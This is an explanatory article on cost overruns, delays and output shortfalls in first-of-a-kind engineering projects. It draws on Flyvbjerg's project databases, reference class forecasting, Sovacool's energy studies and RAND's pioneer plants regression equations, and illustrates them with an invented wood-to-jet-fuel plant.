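# Cost overruns and delays in first-of-a-kind engineering projects

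## What is a first-of-a-kind project, and what counts as an overrun?

A first-of-a-kind (FOAK) project is the first full-scale build of a new design or process, such as the first reactor of a new type or the first factory to run a new chemical reaction at commercial size. Once builders and suppliers have had some practice, further copies of the same design are called nth-of-a-kind (NOAK). The value of n isn't settled, but *Why FOAK Nuclear Reactors are So Expensive*, a briefing from the Washington think tank Third Way, puts it at roughly five for nuclear reactors.

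Many first-of-a-kind projects cost more than their sponsors expected, open late and then run below capacity. The executive summary of *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025), a report on the newest American reactors, extends this warning to any complex technology that requires a large capital investment. Overruns are hard to compare, however, unless people agree on terms. Two people can correctly report overruns of 20% and 200% for the same finished plant because they mean different things by "expected", and often by "cost".

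### First for whom?

In the simplest sense, a project is first-of-a-kind if nobody has built the thing at full scale before, but novelty comes in degrees. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) studied 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants for RAND, an American research institute, in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. They treated technology as unproven if it involved new chemical steps, new equipment, new raw materials or a large jump in the size of a familiar unit. A RAND "pioneer plant" might therefore have one unfamiliar unit and a dozen ordinary ones. The researchers also noted that very few process plants are exact copies of an earlier one, even those the industry calls standard.

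A design can also be new to a country after being built elsewhere. The World Nuclear Association's *Licensing and Project Development of New Nuclear Plants* introduced the term first-in-a-country for such projects. One example is Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where the French state-owned utility EDF is building two reactors of a large European type called the EPR. Hinkley is not the first EPR, but its managing director, Stuart Crooks, told staff in January 2024 that British regulations had required 7,000 changes to the design, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost*. These are EDF's own figures, and it had a budget increase to explain, but even allowing for that, the British plant is not simply a copy of earlier EPRs.

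A project can also be first-of-a-kind because the firm or workforce has never done the job, or has forgotten how. Britain's last nuclear station before Hinkley was Sizewell B, which began construction in 1987 and entered operation in 1995 (Hall 2022, *Hinkley Point C HPC site visit*). In the same message, Crooks spoke of relearning nuclear skills, creating a supply chain and training a workforce after a long pause. Crooks also said that performance improved by 20–30% when crews repeated work on the identical second unit. Some of that gain probably came from having a finished design, which the first unit lacked, rather than from practice.

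A project can be first in all of these ways or in only one, and this affects what its builders could have known. Builders can't look up the answer to a problem that has not yet come up at any plant, but a country that imports a working design can at least ask the people who already run plants of that design.

### The life of a project

Merrow and colleagues divided a plant project into stages and recorded how long each took in their sample. The stages overlap, so the averages do not add up to the length of a typical project.

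| Stage | Average length (months) | Range (months) | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 | Rough "conceptual" figure for screening, target accuracy ±30–40% |
| Project definition | 14 | 0–54 | Preliminary estimate |
| Detailed engineering | 20 | 4–57 | Budget estimate once engineering is 30% or more complete; sometimes a definitive one near the end, target about ±5% |
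| Construction | 24 | 4–53 | Frequent updates, for cost control |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 | Earlier estimates should already include it |

During research and development, a team establishes that the process works, usually in a laboratory or a small test unit. If too much remains uncertain, the company may pay for a pilot plant, a small version of the eventual plant with the key units joined together. Pilots are expensive. Merrow and colleagues found that some companies were wary of skipping them, while others were willing to go straight from the laboratory bench to commercial scale and build a pilot only as a last resort. Some programmes, especially reactor programmes, add a demonstration plant after the pilot. It is close to commercial size and is meant mainly to prove that the process works under real operating conditions, with profit secondary.

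Project definition sets a plant's scope, layout, flows of material and heat, major equipment and site. Detailed engineering then produces the drawings and specifications that contractors build from. A full engineering design can cost 10% or more of the price of the whole plant, so approving the design is normally the same as deciding to build. Managers therefore tend to commit to a project based on the preliminary estimate, before most of the detailed drawings exist.

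Construction usually begins with the design less than half complete, although owners of pioneer plants may wait longer. The last stage is start-up, when operators run the equipment on air or water, then at working temperature and pressure, and finally with the real materials. Companies usually allow one to six months for start-up. Most plants in the RAND sample finished within four months, but the average was seven, so a few must have taken much longer. Undetected design faults generally appear only at this stage, after the money has been spent, and major ones occur almost exclusively in pioneer plants.

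RAND sorted the estimates made during a project into five numbered classes. AACE International, a professional association of cost engineers, has a similar scheme in its *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020), which ties each class to how much of the project's scope is defined.

Most estimates also include a contingency, a sum for costs that will probably arise but have no line of their own in the budget. With new technology, estimators add extra contingency for the parts they know to be uncertain. Merrow and colleagues noted that even a thorough analysis usually misses some problems, so estimators set no money aside for them.

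### Measuring the gap

A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate:

overrun = (actual − estimate) ÷ estimate × 100%

Researchers also report overruns as a ratio. If actual cost divided by estimated cost is 1.52, the overrun is 52%. RAND instead divided the estimate by the actual cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice its estimate, an overrun of 100%. Multiples and percentages are also easy to confuse. The Sydney Opera House cost 14 times its original estimate, an overrun of about 1,300%.

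The estimate in the formula is the baseline, and a project has several possible baselines. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, use the budget in force at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who made that decision had good information. They accept the budget at contract signing as the right baseline for judging a contractor, but their critics would use it more generally, which makes overruns look smaller. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues add that the real decision often comes years before the formal one, when a project passes a point of no return, and that the overrun against that earlier budget is typically much higher.

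Inflation is the other source of confusion. Costs in current prices are the sums paid each year, while costs in constant prices restate every payment in the money of one chosen year. The two can differ greatly on a slow project. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a survey of case studies and statistics, lists 11 hydroelectric projects by the Swedish utility Vattenfall with an average overrun of 82.5% in current prices and 21.6% in constant prices.

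Suppose a company wants to build a plant that turns wood chips into jet fuel. A feasibility study puts the cost at $800 million. Three years later, the board approves the project with a budget of $1,000 million and a six-year schedule. When the company signs the main contract, it knows more and raises the budget to $1,500 million. Construction goes badly, and the plant opens ten years after the board's decision. It has cost $1,800 million in the prices of the decision year. But prices have risen by 5% a year, and the company spent the typical dollar about six years after the decision, so it has paid about $2,400 million.

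| Baseline | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Revised budget at contract, $1,500m | $1,800m (constant prices) | 20% |
| Budget at decision to build, $1,000m | $1,800m (constant prices) | 80% |
| Budget at decision to build, $1,000m | $2,400m (current prices) | 140% |
| Feasibility study, $800m | $2,400m (current prices) | 200% |

Every row is arithmetically correct, but the last is the least useful because it starts from the earliest estimate and also compares prices from about nine years apart. In decision-year prices, the $800 million becomes about $926 million, and the overrun drops to 94%. The second row follows the usual research convention. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) apply it to some 11,000 projects in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, and warn that their figures would be significantly higher if they included inflation or used an early feasibility study as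 the baseline.

Hinkley Point C shows the same spread. BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026) gives the estimate at the project's launch in 2016 as £18 billion. EDF (2026) now expects £35 billion in 2015 prices, an overrun of about 94% if the final cost matches that estimate. Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment*, citing the Financial Times, puts the same estimate at almost £49 billion in today's money. Comparing £49 billion with £18 billion gives 172%, but that figure counts a decade of inflation as part of the overrun.

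All of these figures leave out a large cost, the interest paid during construction. Power-plant economists usually quote the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night, with no interest to pay. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion plants, approximates the interest with a formula whose main term is half the annual cost of capital multiplied by the years of construction. For the jet-fuel plant at 6% a year, that adds 18% to the planned cost for a six-year build and 30% to the actual cost for a ten-year one, which raises the overrun from 80% to 98%. Delay therefore increases the total cost even when it adds no steel or labour, but overrun statistics typically exclude financing.

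Researchers measure schedule overrun like cost overrun, with time in place of money, and commonly count from the final investment decision to the day the project goes into service. The invented plant took ten years instead of the planned six, an overrun of 67%. At Hinkley, the expected time to the first unit's start-up has grown from about nine years to about fourteen.

A plant can also underperform after it opens. Merrow and colleagues defined a performance shortfall as a plant's failure to make the quantity it was designed for at acceptable quality. They excluded periods when customers or raw materials were lacking, since the plant itself did not cause those. For power stations, the common measure is the load factor, the electricity produced as a share of what the station would have produced at full power all the time. A shortfall makes a cost overrun worse. If the jet-fuel plant cost 1.8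 times its budget and makes only 60% of its planned output, the company has spent three times as much capital per litre as the board approved.

### Surprise and difficulty

Everything in the last few paragraphs measures surprise, meaning the gap between forecast and result, rather than difficulty, which is how much money and time the project takes regardless of the forecast.

Suppose a perfect forecaster had told the board that the jet-fuel plant would cost $1,800 million and take ten years, and the board had approved it on those terms. The overrun would be zero on both cost and schedule, though the plant would be just as expensive and take just as long to build. The forecast would have given the board a chance to reject the project or ask for a different design, which may be worth a great deal, but it would not have made the concrete, welding or chemistry any easier.

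The RAND researchers expected the new environmental and safety rules of the 1970s to be a major reason for bad estimates. They were, in their own words, "almost completely wrong". The rules probably did make plants more expensive, but estimators had mostly seen them coming and budgeted for them, so they added little to overruns. Hong Kong may be another case of high costs that were budgeted for. Budget increases there need formal approval from the Legislative Council, which is a strong reason to start with a high figure. *Why do projects go over budget so often*, an article from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, calls the result a trade of affordability for predictability, as the city's construction costs are among the highest in the world.

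Merrow and colleagues point out that an innovative plant may overrun its estimate far more than a conventional one would and still cost considerably less than the technology it replaces.

Some writers use "overrun" to describe how difficult a project was rather than how far it exceeded its forecast. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compare two cost models of the same type of American reactor in 1987 dollars. One reflects the better-run projects of the period, with an overnight cost of $1.456 billion and a schedule of 72 months. The other reflects the median project, at $2.529 billion and 98 months. Forsyth and colleagues call the difference an overrun, although it measures the gap between the median project and good practice. A utility that had budgeted for the median plant and built it at that cost would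 have had no overrun in the ordinary sense, but a 74% overrun in theirs.

Surprise often has a human source. Optimism bias is the sincere tendency to expect one's plans to go better, faster and more cheaply than they will. In planning, people also call it the planning fallacy. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understatement of cost or risk to win approval for a project. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why the estimates always came out low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

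Both causes produce a low estimate and later an overrun, and the size of the overrun does not reveal which was responsible. A low estimate can also have another cause. The plant owners whom the RAND team interviewed distrusted figures from the developers of new processes, partly because the developers had something to sell, and partly because most of them had little experience of designing and building plants and might not have known better.

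## How often do large projects run over, and by how much?

To judge whether first-of-a-kind projects do unusually badly, we need to know how large projects do in general. In the 1990s nobody had compared estimates with final costs for enough finished projects to say. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) made that comparison for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. On average they cost 28% more than estimated, in constant prices, and 86% of them cost more than the estimate. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

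*How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023), a popular book, draws on a collection that has grown to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Only 8.5% of the projects met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% of all projects also delivered the benefits their sponsors had promised. The other 91.5% includes projects that finished on budget but late, so the share that went over budget is lower.

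Reviewers of the book disagree about which projects its mean cost overrun of 62% covers. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* applies it to all projects, while Levinson (2023), in *'How Big Things Get Done' Review*, applies it to major building projects. Levinson is right, as Flyvbjerg and Gardner's sentence is about "a major building project". An average over the whole database would tell a planner little, because the types of project differ enormously and the average would depend on how many of each the team had collected.

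### Overruns by type

Flyvbjerg and Gardner's table covers 25 types of project and measures cost overruns in constant prices, from a baseline set at the decision to build. Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* cites mean overruns from the table of 238% for nuclear waste storage, 120% for nuclear power, 13% for wind power and 1% for solar.

The table also gives the share of projects that overran by 50% or more (the tail) and the mean overrun among them. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces these figures for a few project types. The last column below is not in the book. It follows from the other three columns and is approximate because their figures are rounded.

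| Project type | Mean overrun | Share in the tail | Mean overrun in the tail | Implied mean for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% | about 20% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% | about 17% |
| Information technology (IT) | 73% | 18% | 447% | about −9% |

A nuclear power station is more likely than not to exceed its budget by at least half, and even the better ones go well over. Roughly four in five IT projects come in a little under budget on average, but the other fifth cost more than five times their budgets. A manager who has run a dozen IT projects without a large overrun could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the risk is small.

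### Fat tails

Flyvbjerg and Gardner find that overruns in most project types are distributed more like wealth than like human height. Height follows a bell curve, so the average is a good guide to the next person's height, but wealth has a fat tail, and one billionaire can change the average of a whole town. Flyvbjerg and Gardner list five exceptions: solar power, wind power, fossil-fuel power stations, electricity transmission and roads.

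Flyvbjerg, Budzier, Aaen and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared the tails of 23 project types, using about 11,000 projects. They used the Pareto distribution, a standard model for fat tails. Under it, the chance that a project costs more than x times its budget is

P(cost > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

where m is the multiple at which the tail starts, and α (alpha) sets how quickly extreme results become rare. A smaller alpha means a fatter tail. If alpha is 2, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter. If alpha is 1, doubling x only halves it.

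The mean of this distribution is m × α ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. We can see why by sorting an invented group of projects, all costing at least twice their budgets (so m is 2), into bands by their ratio of cost to budget. Each band's contribution to the group's average is its share of the projects multiplied by their typical ratio.

| Cost as a multiple of budget | Share of projects, α = 2 | Adds to the average | Share of projects, α = 1 | Adds to the average |
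|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 75% | 2.00 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 4 to 8 | 19% | 1.00 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 8 to 16 | 4.7% | 0.50 | 12.5% | 1.39 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.2% | 0.25 | 6.3% | 1.39 |
| Over 32 | 0.4% | 0.25 | 6.3% | no limit |

When alpha is 2, each band adds half as much to the average as the one before, and the average is 4 times the budget. When alpha is 1, each band holds half as many projects as the one before, but they cost twice as much, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. When alpha is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

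Any real group of finished projects has a finite average, and sponsors run out of money. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average never settles, because however many projects a researcher collects, another eventually turns up that is expensive enough to shift it to a new level. IT was the only one of the 23 project types with an alpha of 1 or less, the range in which the mean is infinite.

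Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, had already reached a similar result with 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Their threshold for an infinite mean is an alpha of 2 instead of 1, but only because they define alpha from the probability density, whose exponent is larger by one. They found an infinite mean in only one stretch of the tail. Estimates of alpha also depend heavily on a few extreme projects, so "infinite" is probably best taken as a warning against relying on averages.

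The same researchers suggest that the tail is fat because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one part can cause problems in others. In their simulation, a fault in a single component caused substantial overruns. This makes the explanation plausible, though other processes can also produce fat tails.

### Reference class forecasting

Even where the mean is unreliable, a planner can find the overrun that 50% or 80% of past projects stayed within. Reference class forecasting uses that figure to set a budget.

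The idea owes a lot to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once set out with some colleagues to write a textbook. They agreed it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the one member with long experience of such books how long they usually took, and the expert couldn't recall any that had taken less than seven years. The group finished after eight.

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to Switzerland's planned underground store for radioactive waste. The Swiss Energy Foundation, which had already called for a bigger safety margin in the official estimate, commissioned the work.

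The forecaster starts by finding finished projects similar to the one being forecast. Budzier and colleagues gathered data on 22 nuclear waste stores, 194 nuclear power projects and 31 underground mines. They found no statistically significant difference in cost overrun between the waste stores and the power projects, but the mines had clearly lower overruns. They therefore dropped the mines and used the other 216 projects as the reference class.

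The forecaster then sorts the overruns in that class from smallest to largest. Half of the 216 projects had cost overruns of 67% or less, 80% had overruns of 202% or less, and the worst had an overrun of 1,900%.

In the last step, the forecaster decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the current estimate. Budzier and colleagues advise changing the uplift only if there is hard evidence that the project is more or less risky than others in its class, because changing it without such evidence can make the estimate too optimistic again.

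| Acceptable chance of overrun | Cost uplift | Schedule uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 20% | 202% | 104% |
| 10% | 281% | 145% |
| 5% | 427% | 163% |

The Swiss store was estimated to need about CHF 14 billion for an even chance of staying within budget and about CHF 25 billion for an 80% chance, compared with the official estimate of CHF 12 billion. The new totals imply that the increases of 67% and 202% were applied to a starting point of a little over CHF 8 billion, presumably the estimate before the Swiss authorities' own allowances for risk.

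The method covers problems nobody thought to list, because those problems have already raised the costs of the projects in the class. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* calls it the only existing method that does so. However, the annex appears to have been written by Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that carried out the Swiss study, and the firm has an interest in the claim. The British government also uses the method to set the uplifts that transport planners add to their estimates, according to its *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*.

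The weak point is the choice of reference class, which is hardest when the project is new. Budzier and colleagues acknowledge that no adequate precedent exists anywhere for the Swiss design. A deep waste store is partly a deep mine, and the 20 mines in their data that went below 300 metres had a median overrun of zero, so including them would have produced a smaller uplift. The data also contained only 11 stores for high-level waste and 11 for less radioactive waste, so a statistical test could easily miss a real difference between stores and power stations.

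### The critics

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) harshly criticized Flyvbjerg's work in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied just as harshly. They disagree partly about whether to measure overruns from the contract budget, as the critics prefer. The choice might matter less than the critics suggest, at least for how often projects overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point to one of Love's own earlier studies, which measured 58 Australian transport projects from the contract budget and found that 55 of them (95%) went over.

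The critics also cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had concluded that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the institute had no early cost figures for 68% of its projects and had assumed that none of those overran in their early stages. Among 51 projects for which the institute's researchers had collected the data themselves, 65% had overrun, and the average overrun was 52%.

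Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the original sample of 258 projects does not represent the world's transport projects, and calculated that a proper sample would need 383. The calculation is mistaken. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied, an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in Iceland as in the United States. They added that the results held up when the database grew to 806 projects and then to 2,062.

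Selection, however, is a more serious problem, and neither a bigger sample nor statistical significance, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues also invoke, solves it. Researchers can only use projects whose owners kept records and were willing to share them. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl conceded this in 2002, but argued that overruns are probably worse than their data show, because well-run projects are more likely to keep good records and managers with bad results have a reason to hide them. That is plausible, but the opposite bias is also possible, since notorious overruns attract auditors and journalists, who publish figures. Outsiders can't easily check, because many owners released their data only under non-disclosure agreements.

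Project managers also sometimes object that the comparison is unfair because the finished project is larger or better than the one in the budget. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* answers that a final cost above the approved budget is still an overrun. This seems right if the question is whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost.

The critics have a stronger case about causes. The 2002 paper attributed low estimates to delusion or deception, which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui call a false choice that ignores how governments procure infrastructure. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, added that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on methodological artifacts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues maintain that behavioural bias is the root cause, but settling the dispute requires evidence from inside the projects.

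### Other people's data

Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent studied 401 power stations and transmission lines in *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*. The mean cost overrun was 66%, and together the projects went over budget by $388 billion. According to the online magazine Grist, the projects came from 57 countries and dated from 1936 to 2014, and more than three-quarters of them overran.

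Sovacool's team also tested several common explanations for overruns. Bigger dams overran by more, but nuclear stations tended to overrun whatever their size, and larger wind and solar farms overran by less than smaller ones. Countries with better governance did no better than others. Over time, overruns shrank markedly for transmission lines and slightly for wind and solar farms, but grew slightly for nuclear stations.

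In 2025 Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu published a larger study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, built up to 2024. According to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025), it includes newer technologies such as hydrogen production and carbon capture, and power plants as small as one megawatt. Laura Hurley of Boston University, where Sovacool works, reports that more than 60% of projects went over budget, the average overrun was about 40%, and the average project finished almost two years late. Nuclear power had the largest cost overrun at 102.5%, while solar and transmission projects often finished early or under budget. The risk of cost escalation was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts, about the size of one very large reactor.

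Power Magazine reports that the projects cost $1,358 billion in total against budgets of $812 billion. That is an overrun of about two-thirds, compared with 40% for the average project. The average counts a small solar farm as heavily as a giant dam, so the gap means that the expensive projects overran by a larger percentage. The newer study covers a different mix of technologies, so the drop in the average overrun from 66% to 40% between the two studies is not good evidence that builders have improved.

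The two research groups roughly agree on nuclear power. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a British MP cited an earlier set of 180 nuclear plants from Sovacool's group, 97% of which went over budget, with a mean overrun of 117%. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's mean is 120%. The median among the 194 nuclear projects in the Swiss study was only 68%, so a minority of projects with very large overruns must be pulling the mean up. The agreement between the two groups is reassuring, although they probably used many of the same reactors.

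These collections give a background rate for each type of project, but they don't sort projects by how new their designs were, so they don't show whether novelty adds to that rate.

### Seventy years without improvement?

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reported that overruns had stayed high and constant over the 70 years with comparable data. *Time is money, but sometimes it costs more* (Rubio-Varas, 2022) disputes this for nuclear power. Budgets and final costs are not available for all reactors, so Rubio-Varas compared lead times, from the first pouring of concrete to commercial operation, for the 628 reactors that had joined the grid by 2020. Only 19 of them, or 3%, took more than 15 years, and lead times have varied much less among reactors started in the past 20 years. Rubio-Varas argues that the worst delays came from circumstances such as high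 interest rates and weak demand for electricity rather than from anything inherent in nuclear power stations.

This evidence does not fully address Flyvbjerg's claim, because lead times measure how long projects took, not how far they ran past their schedules. A reactor that took eight years counts the same whether its builders had planned for five years or eight.

The figures also leave out reactors that were still unfinished in 2020, such as the first two European EPRs, which began construction in Finland in 2005 and in France in 2007. Counting them would have made the recent record look considerably worse.

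Build times also vary by region. Rubio-Varas notes that two-thirds of the projects started after 2000 were in China and Russia. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) found that lead times had tended to rise in Western countries but stayed comparatively short and stable in East Asia. The trade magazine ENR puts the median build time for China's 51 reactors since 1990 at under six years, against 13 years in Europe after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Part of the worldwide improvement probably reflects a shift in where companies build reactors, and Western builders may not have got any faster.

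Budzier and colleagues examined nuclear projects that had opened since the 1960s and found that the risk of cost overruns had not fallen over time. But Rubio-Varas is right that when and where a project is built make a large difference. A Chinese utility planning its next reactor would do better to use recent Chinese reactors as its reference class than all 194 reactors in the Oxford database.

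## What happens when a new industrial process is built for the first time?

Unlike the overrun databases, RAND's Pioneer Plants Study recorded how novel each of its 44 process plant projects was. The US Department of Energy paid for the study because it expected to subsidise plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, and needed to know what they would really cost. Too few such plants existed to study, so Merrow and colleagues looked at similar commercial plants in the United States and Canada. Thirty-four firms supplied about 400 facts on each plant, on condition that RAND never published anything that could identify one. A few of the plants used only familiar technology, so the team could compare the pioneers with them.

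### How low the estimates were

Forty of the plants had usable cost estimates, with 106 estimates in total. The researchers converted every figure to 1980 prices and corrected for wrong inflation forecasts. They asked the firms how much strikes, bad weather and newly imposed regulations had cost, and subtracted those sums. They also adjusted nine estimates because the owner built a plant of a different size or with different products. The table shows the remaining gaps between estimated and actual costs, and its last column gives the overrun for a plant with the average ratio.

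| Estimate | Accuracy that estimators expected | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Number of estimates | Overrun at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, conceptual | ±40% | 49% | 7 | 104% |
| Class 1, before the preliminary estimate | ±30% | 62% | 18 | 61% |
| Class 2, preliminary | ±20% | 78% | 30 | 28% |
| Class 3, budget | ±10% | 83% | 27 | 20% |
| Class 4, definitive | ±5% | 93% | 24 | 8% |

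In this sample the average estimate was too low at every stage, even when engineers had nearly finished the design. Estimators had expected their errors to fall evenly on either side of the true cost. The errors in early estimates also varied so much that no single correction would have fixed them. Doubling every conceptual estimate would have been about right on average but badly wrong for many individual plants.

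Managers usually commit to a plant based on the preliminary estimate, which actual costs typically exceeded by 28%. The 258 transport projects in the previous section had the same average overrun, but RAND excluded the effects of strikes, weather and new regulations, so its unadjusted overrun would be higher.

Firms commonly blamed their overruns on outside events, inflation and changes of scope, such as a decision to build a bigger plant. Before any adjustment, the average estimate was about 27% below the final cost. Outside events and scope changes together explained only about a quarter of that shortfall. The true share may be even smaller, because the firms reported the cost of each event themselves and had more reason to exaggerate it than to understate it.

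This result may not hold for much larger projects. *Construction Cost Growth for New Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities* (Kubic, 2014) summarizes a later study, led by Merrow, of 47 projects that each cost more than $500 million in 1987 dollars. The 16 process plants in that study cost on average 1.67 times what was estimated at the start of detailed design. Across all 47 projects, regulatory trouble was the best predictor of cost growth, adding from about 20% for a refinery to 130% for an American nuclear station. Regulation accounted for little of the cost growth in the mostly medium-sized plants of the 1981 study, but for much of it in reactors.

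### The cost equation

Merrow and colleagues then looked for features of a plant, and of an estimate, that went with a low ratio of estimate to actual cost. They used multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of several variables that comes closest to the observed results. The best equation was

estimate ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111K − dP

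- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology never used commercially.
- I is a rating from 0 to 5, by the company's engineers, of how much trouble impurities caused during development. Many processes send unreacted material round again, and small amounts of unwanted chemicals build up on each pass. They can corrode equipment or ruin a catalyst, and the owner may have to add a cleaning unit that nobody had budgeted for.
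- C is the number of linked processing steps in the plant.
- K is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate includes: land, initial stocks such as spare parts and catalysts, and the wages of staff before opening. The researchers suspected that it really measures how thorough the estimate is in general.
- P is project definition, on a scale that runs backwards, from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for an undefined one. It adds a score for how far engineering has got to the average of four scores for knowledge of the site: layout, soil and water, environmental rules, and health and safety rules.
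- d is the weight on P. It is 0.0636 while the process is still in research and development, and 0.0401 once someone has shown that it works at commercial scale or close to it.

The table applies the equation to an early and a late estimate for a plant like the invented one in the first section, which turns wood chips into jet fuel. The example assumes that the plant has six steps, that half of its cost is in new technology, and that impurities have caused moderate problems.

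| Term | Early estimate | Effect | Late estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.122 | | 1.122 |
| New technology (N) | 50% | −0.149 | 50% | −0.149 |
| Impurities (I) | 3 | −0.064 | 3 | −0.064 |
| Complexity (C) | 6 | −0.068 | 6 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness (K) | 33% | +0.037 | 100% | +0.111 |
| Project definition (P) | 6, process in research | −0.382 | 2, process proven | −0.080 |
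| **Estimate ÷ actual cost** | | **0.50** | | **0.87** |
| **Overrun** | | **101%** | | **15%** |

The plant is the same in both cases, and about four-fifths of the improvement comes from project definition and the proven process. There are two problems with concluding from this that the owner could avoid most of the overrun by doing more paperwork before announcing a price.

The equation describes correlations in the sample, and some parts of project definition require testing. An owner can pay for a soil survey at any time, but engineers can't finish the drawings for a reactor until they know how it will behave. None of the estimates in RAND's sample reached full definition while the process was still in research. Moving from the early column to the late one therefore requires money and time for pilot or demonstration work.

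The equation also measures surprise and not difficulty. Better definition may mostly raise the estimate, without making the plant any cheaper.

The equation accounts for 83% of the variation among the 106 estimates, and its predictions were within ten percentage points of the true ratio for 88 of them. Even so, the range within one standard error of the early result covers overruns from about 73% to 142%.

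### Plants that opened and ran below capacity

A plant's design capacity, or nameplate capacity, is the output it should produce if everything works. Financial plans usually assume 85–95% of it, to leave time for maintenance. RAND used monthly data from 43 plants and judged each by its average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, when the ordinary early problems should have been over.

The 43 plants averaged 72% of their capacity. Of these, 22 missed the 85% mark, and ten produced half their capacity or less. Owners later permanently lowered the official capacity of many of the worst plants, and most of those owners reported losing money on them.

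The team illustrated the cost of such shortfalls with a hypothetical $1.6 billion plant making oil from shale. If the plant ran at 85% of capacity, its owner could earn a 15% return by selling the oil for less than $40 a barrel. If it ran at 50% throughout its 20-year life, the price would have to be above $60. If it ran at 30% for three years and 90% after that, the price would have to be above $50, because early income is worth the most.

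New technology made a large difference to output. The nine plants with no commercially new steps averaged 94% of capacity in months 7 to 12, while the other 34 averaged 66%. The type of material a plant handled mattered about as much. The 28 plants that handled mainly liquids or gases averaged 84%, and the 15 that handled mainly solids averaged 49%. Only two of those 15 reached 85%. The researchers found no link between output and a plant's size, cost or year of completion.

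Their equation for output, as a percentage of design capacity, was

output = 85.8 − 9.69S + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.9 (if the plant handles mainly solids)

S is the number of new steps. W is the engineers' rating, again from 0 to 5, of how hard it was to develop a way of handling the plant's waste. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that came from measurements at earlier commercial plants. For the jet-fuel plant, which takes in solid wood, suppose that two steps are new, waste was a moderate problem (2) and 30% of the balance equations came from earlier plants:

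85.8 − 19.4 + 9.9 − 8.2 − 17.9 = 50%

If the early cost estimate was also as far off as the cost equation predicts, the plant costs twice its estimate and produces half its capacity. If the business plan assumed output at 90% of capacity, the owner has spent about 3.6 times the planned capital per litre of fuel.

### Where the design numbers come from

Heat and mass balance equations describe the heat and material that enter and leave each step of a plant, such as the hourly tonnage and temperature of slurry, or the amounts of steam and waste gas. These equations are used to size every vessel, pump, pipe and heater. Engineers can use measurements from an earlier commercial plant if one has run the same step, but otherwise they have to calculate the flows from chemical theory.

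Of all the measures of new technology that RAND tried, the share of balance equations taken from earlier plants had the strongest link with output. The correlation was 0.76, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Plants with more new steps tended to have lower output, with a correlation of −0.67. The researchers were surprised that the two measures were almost unrelated. The number of new steps alone explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the balance equations raised that to 80%.

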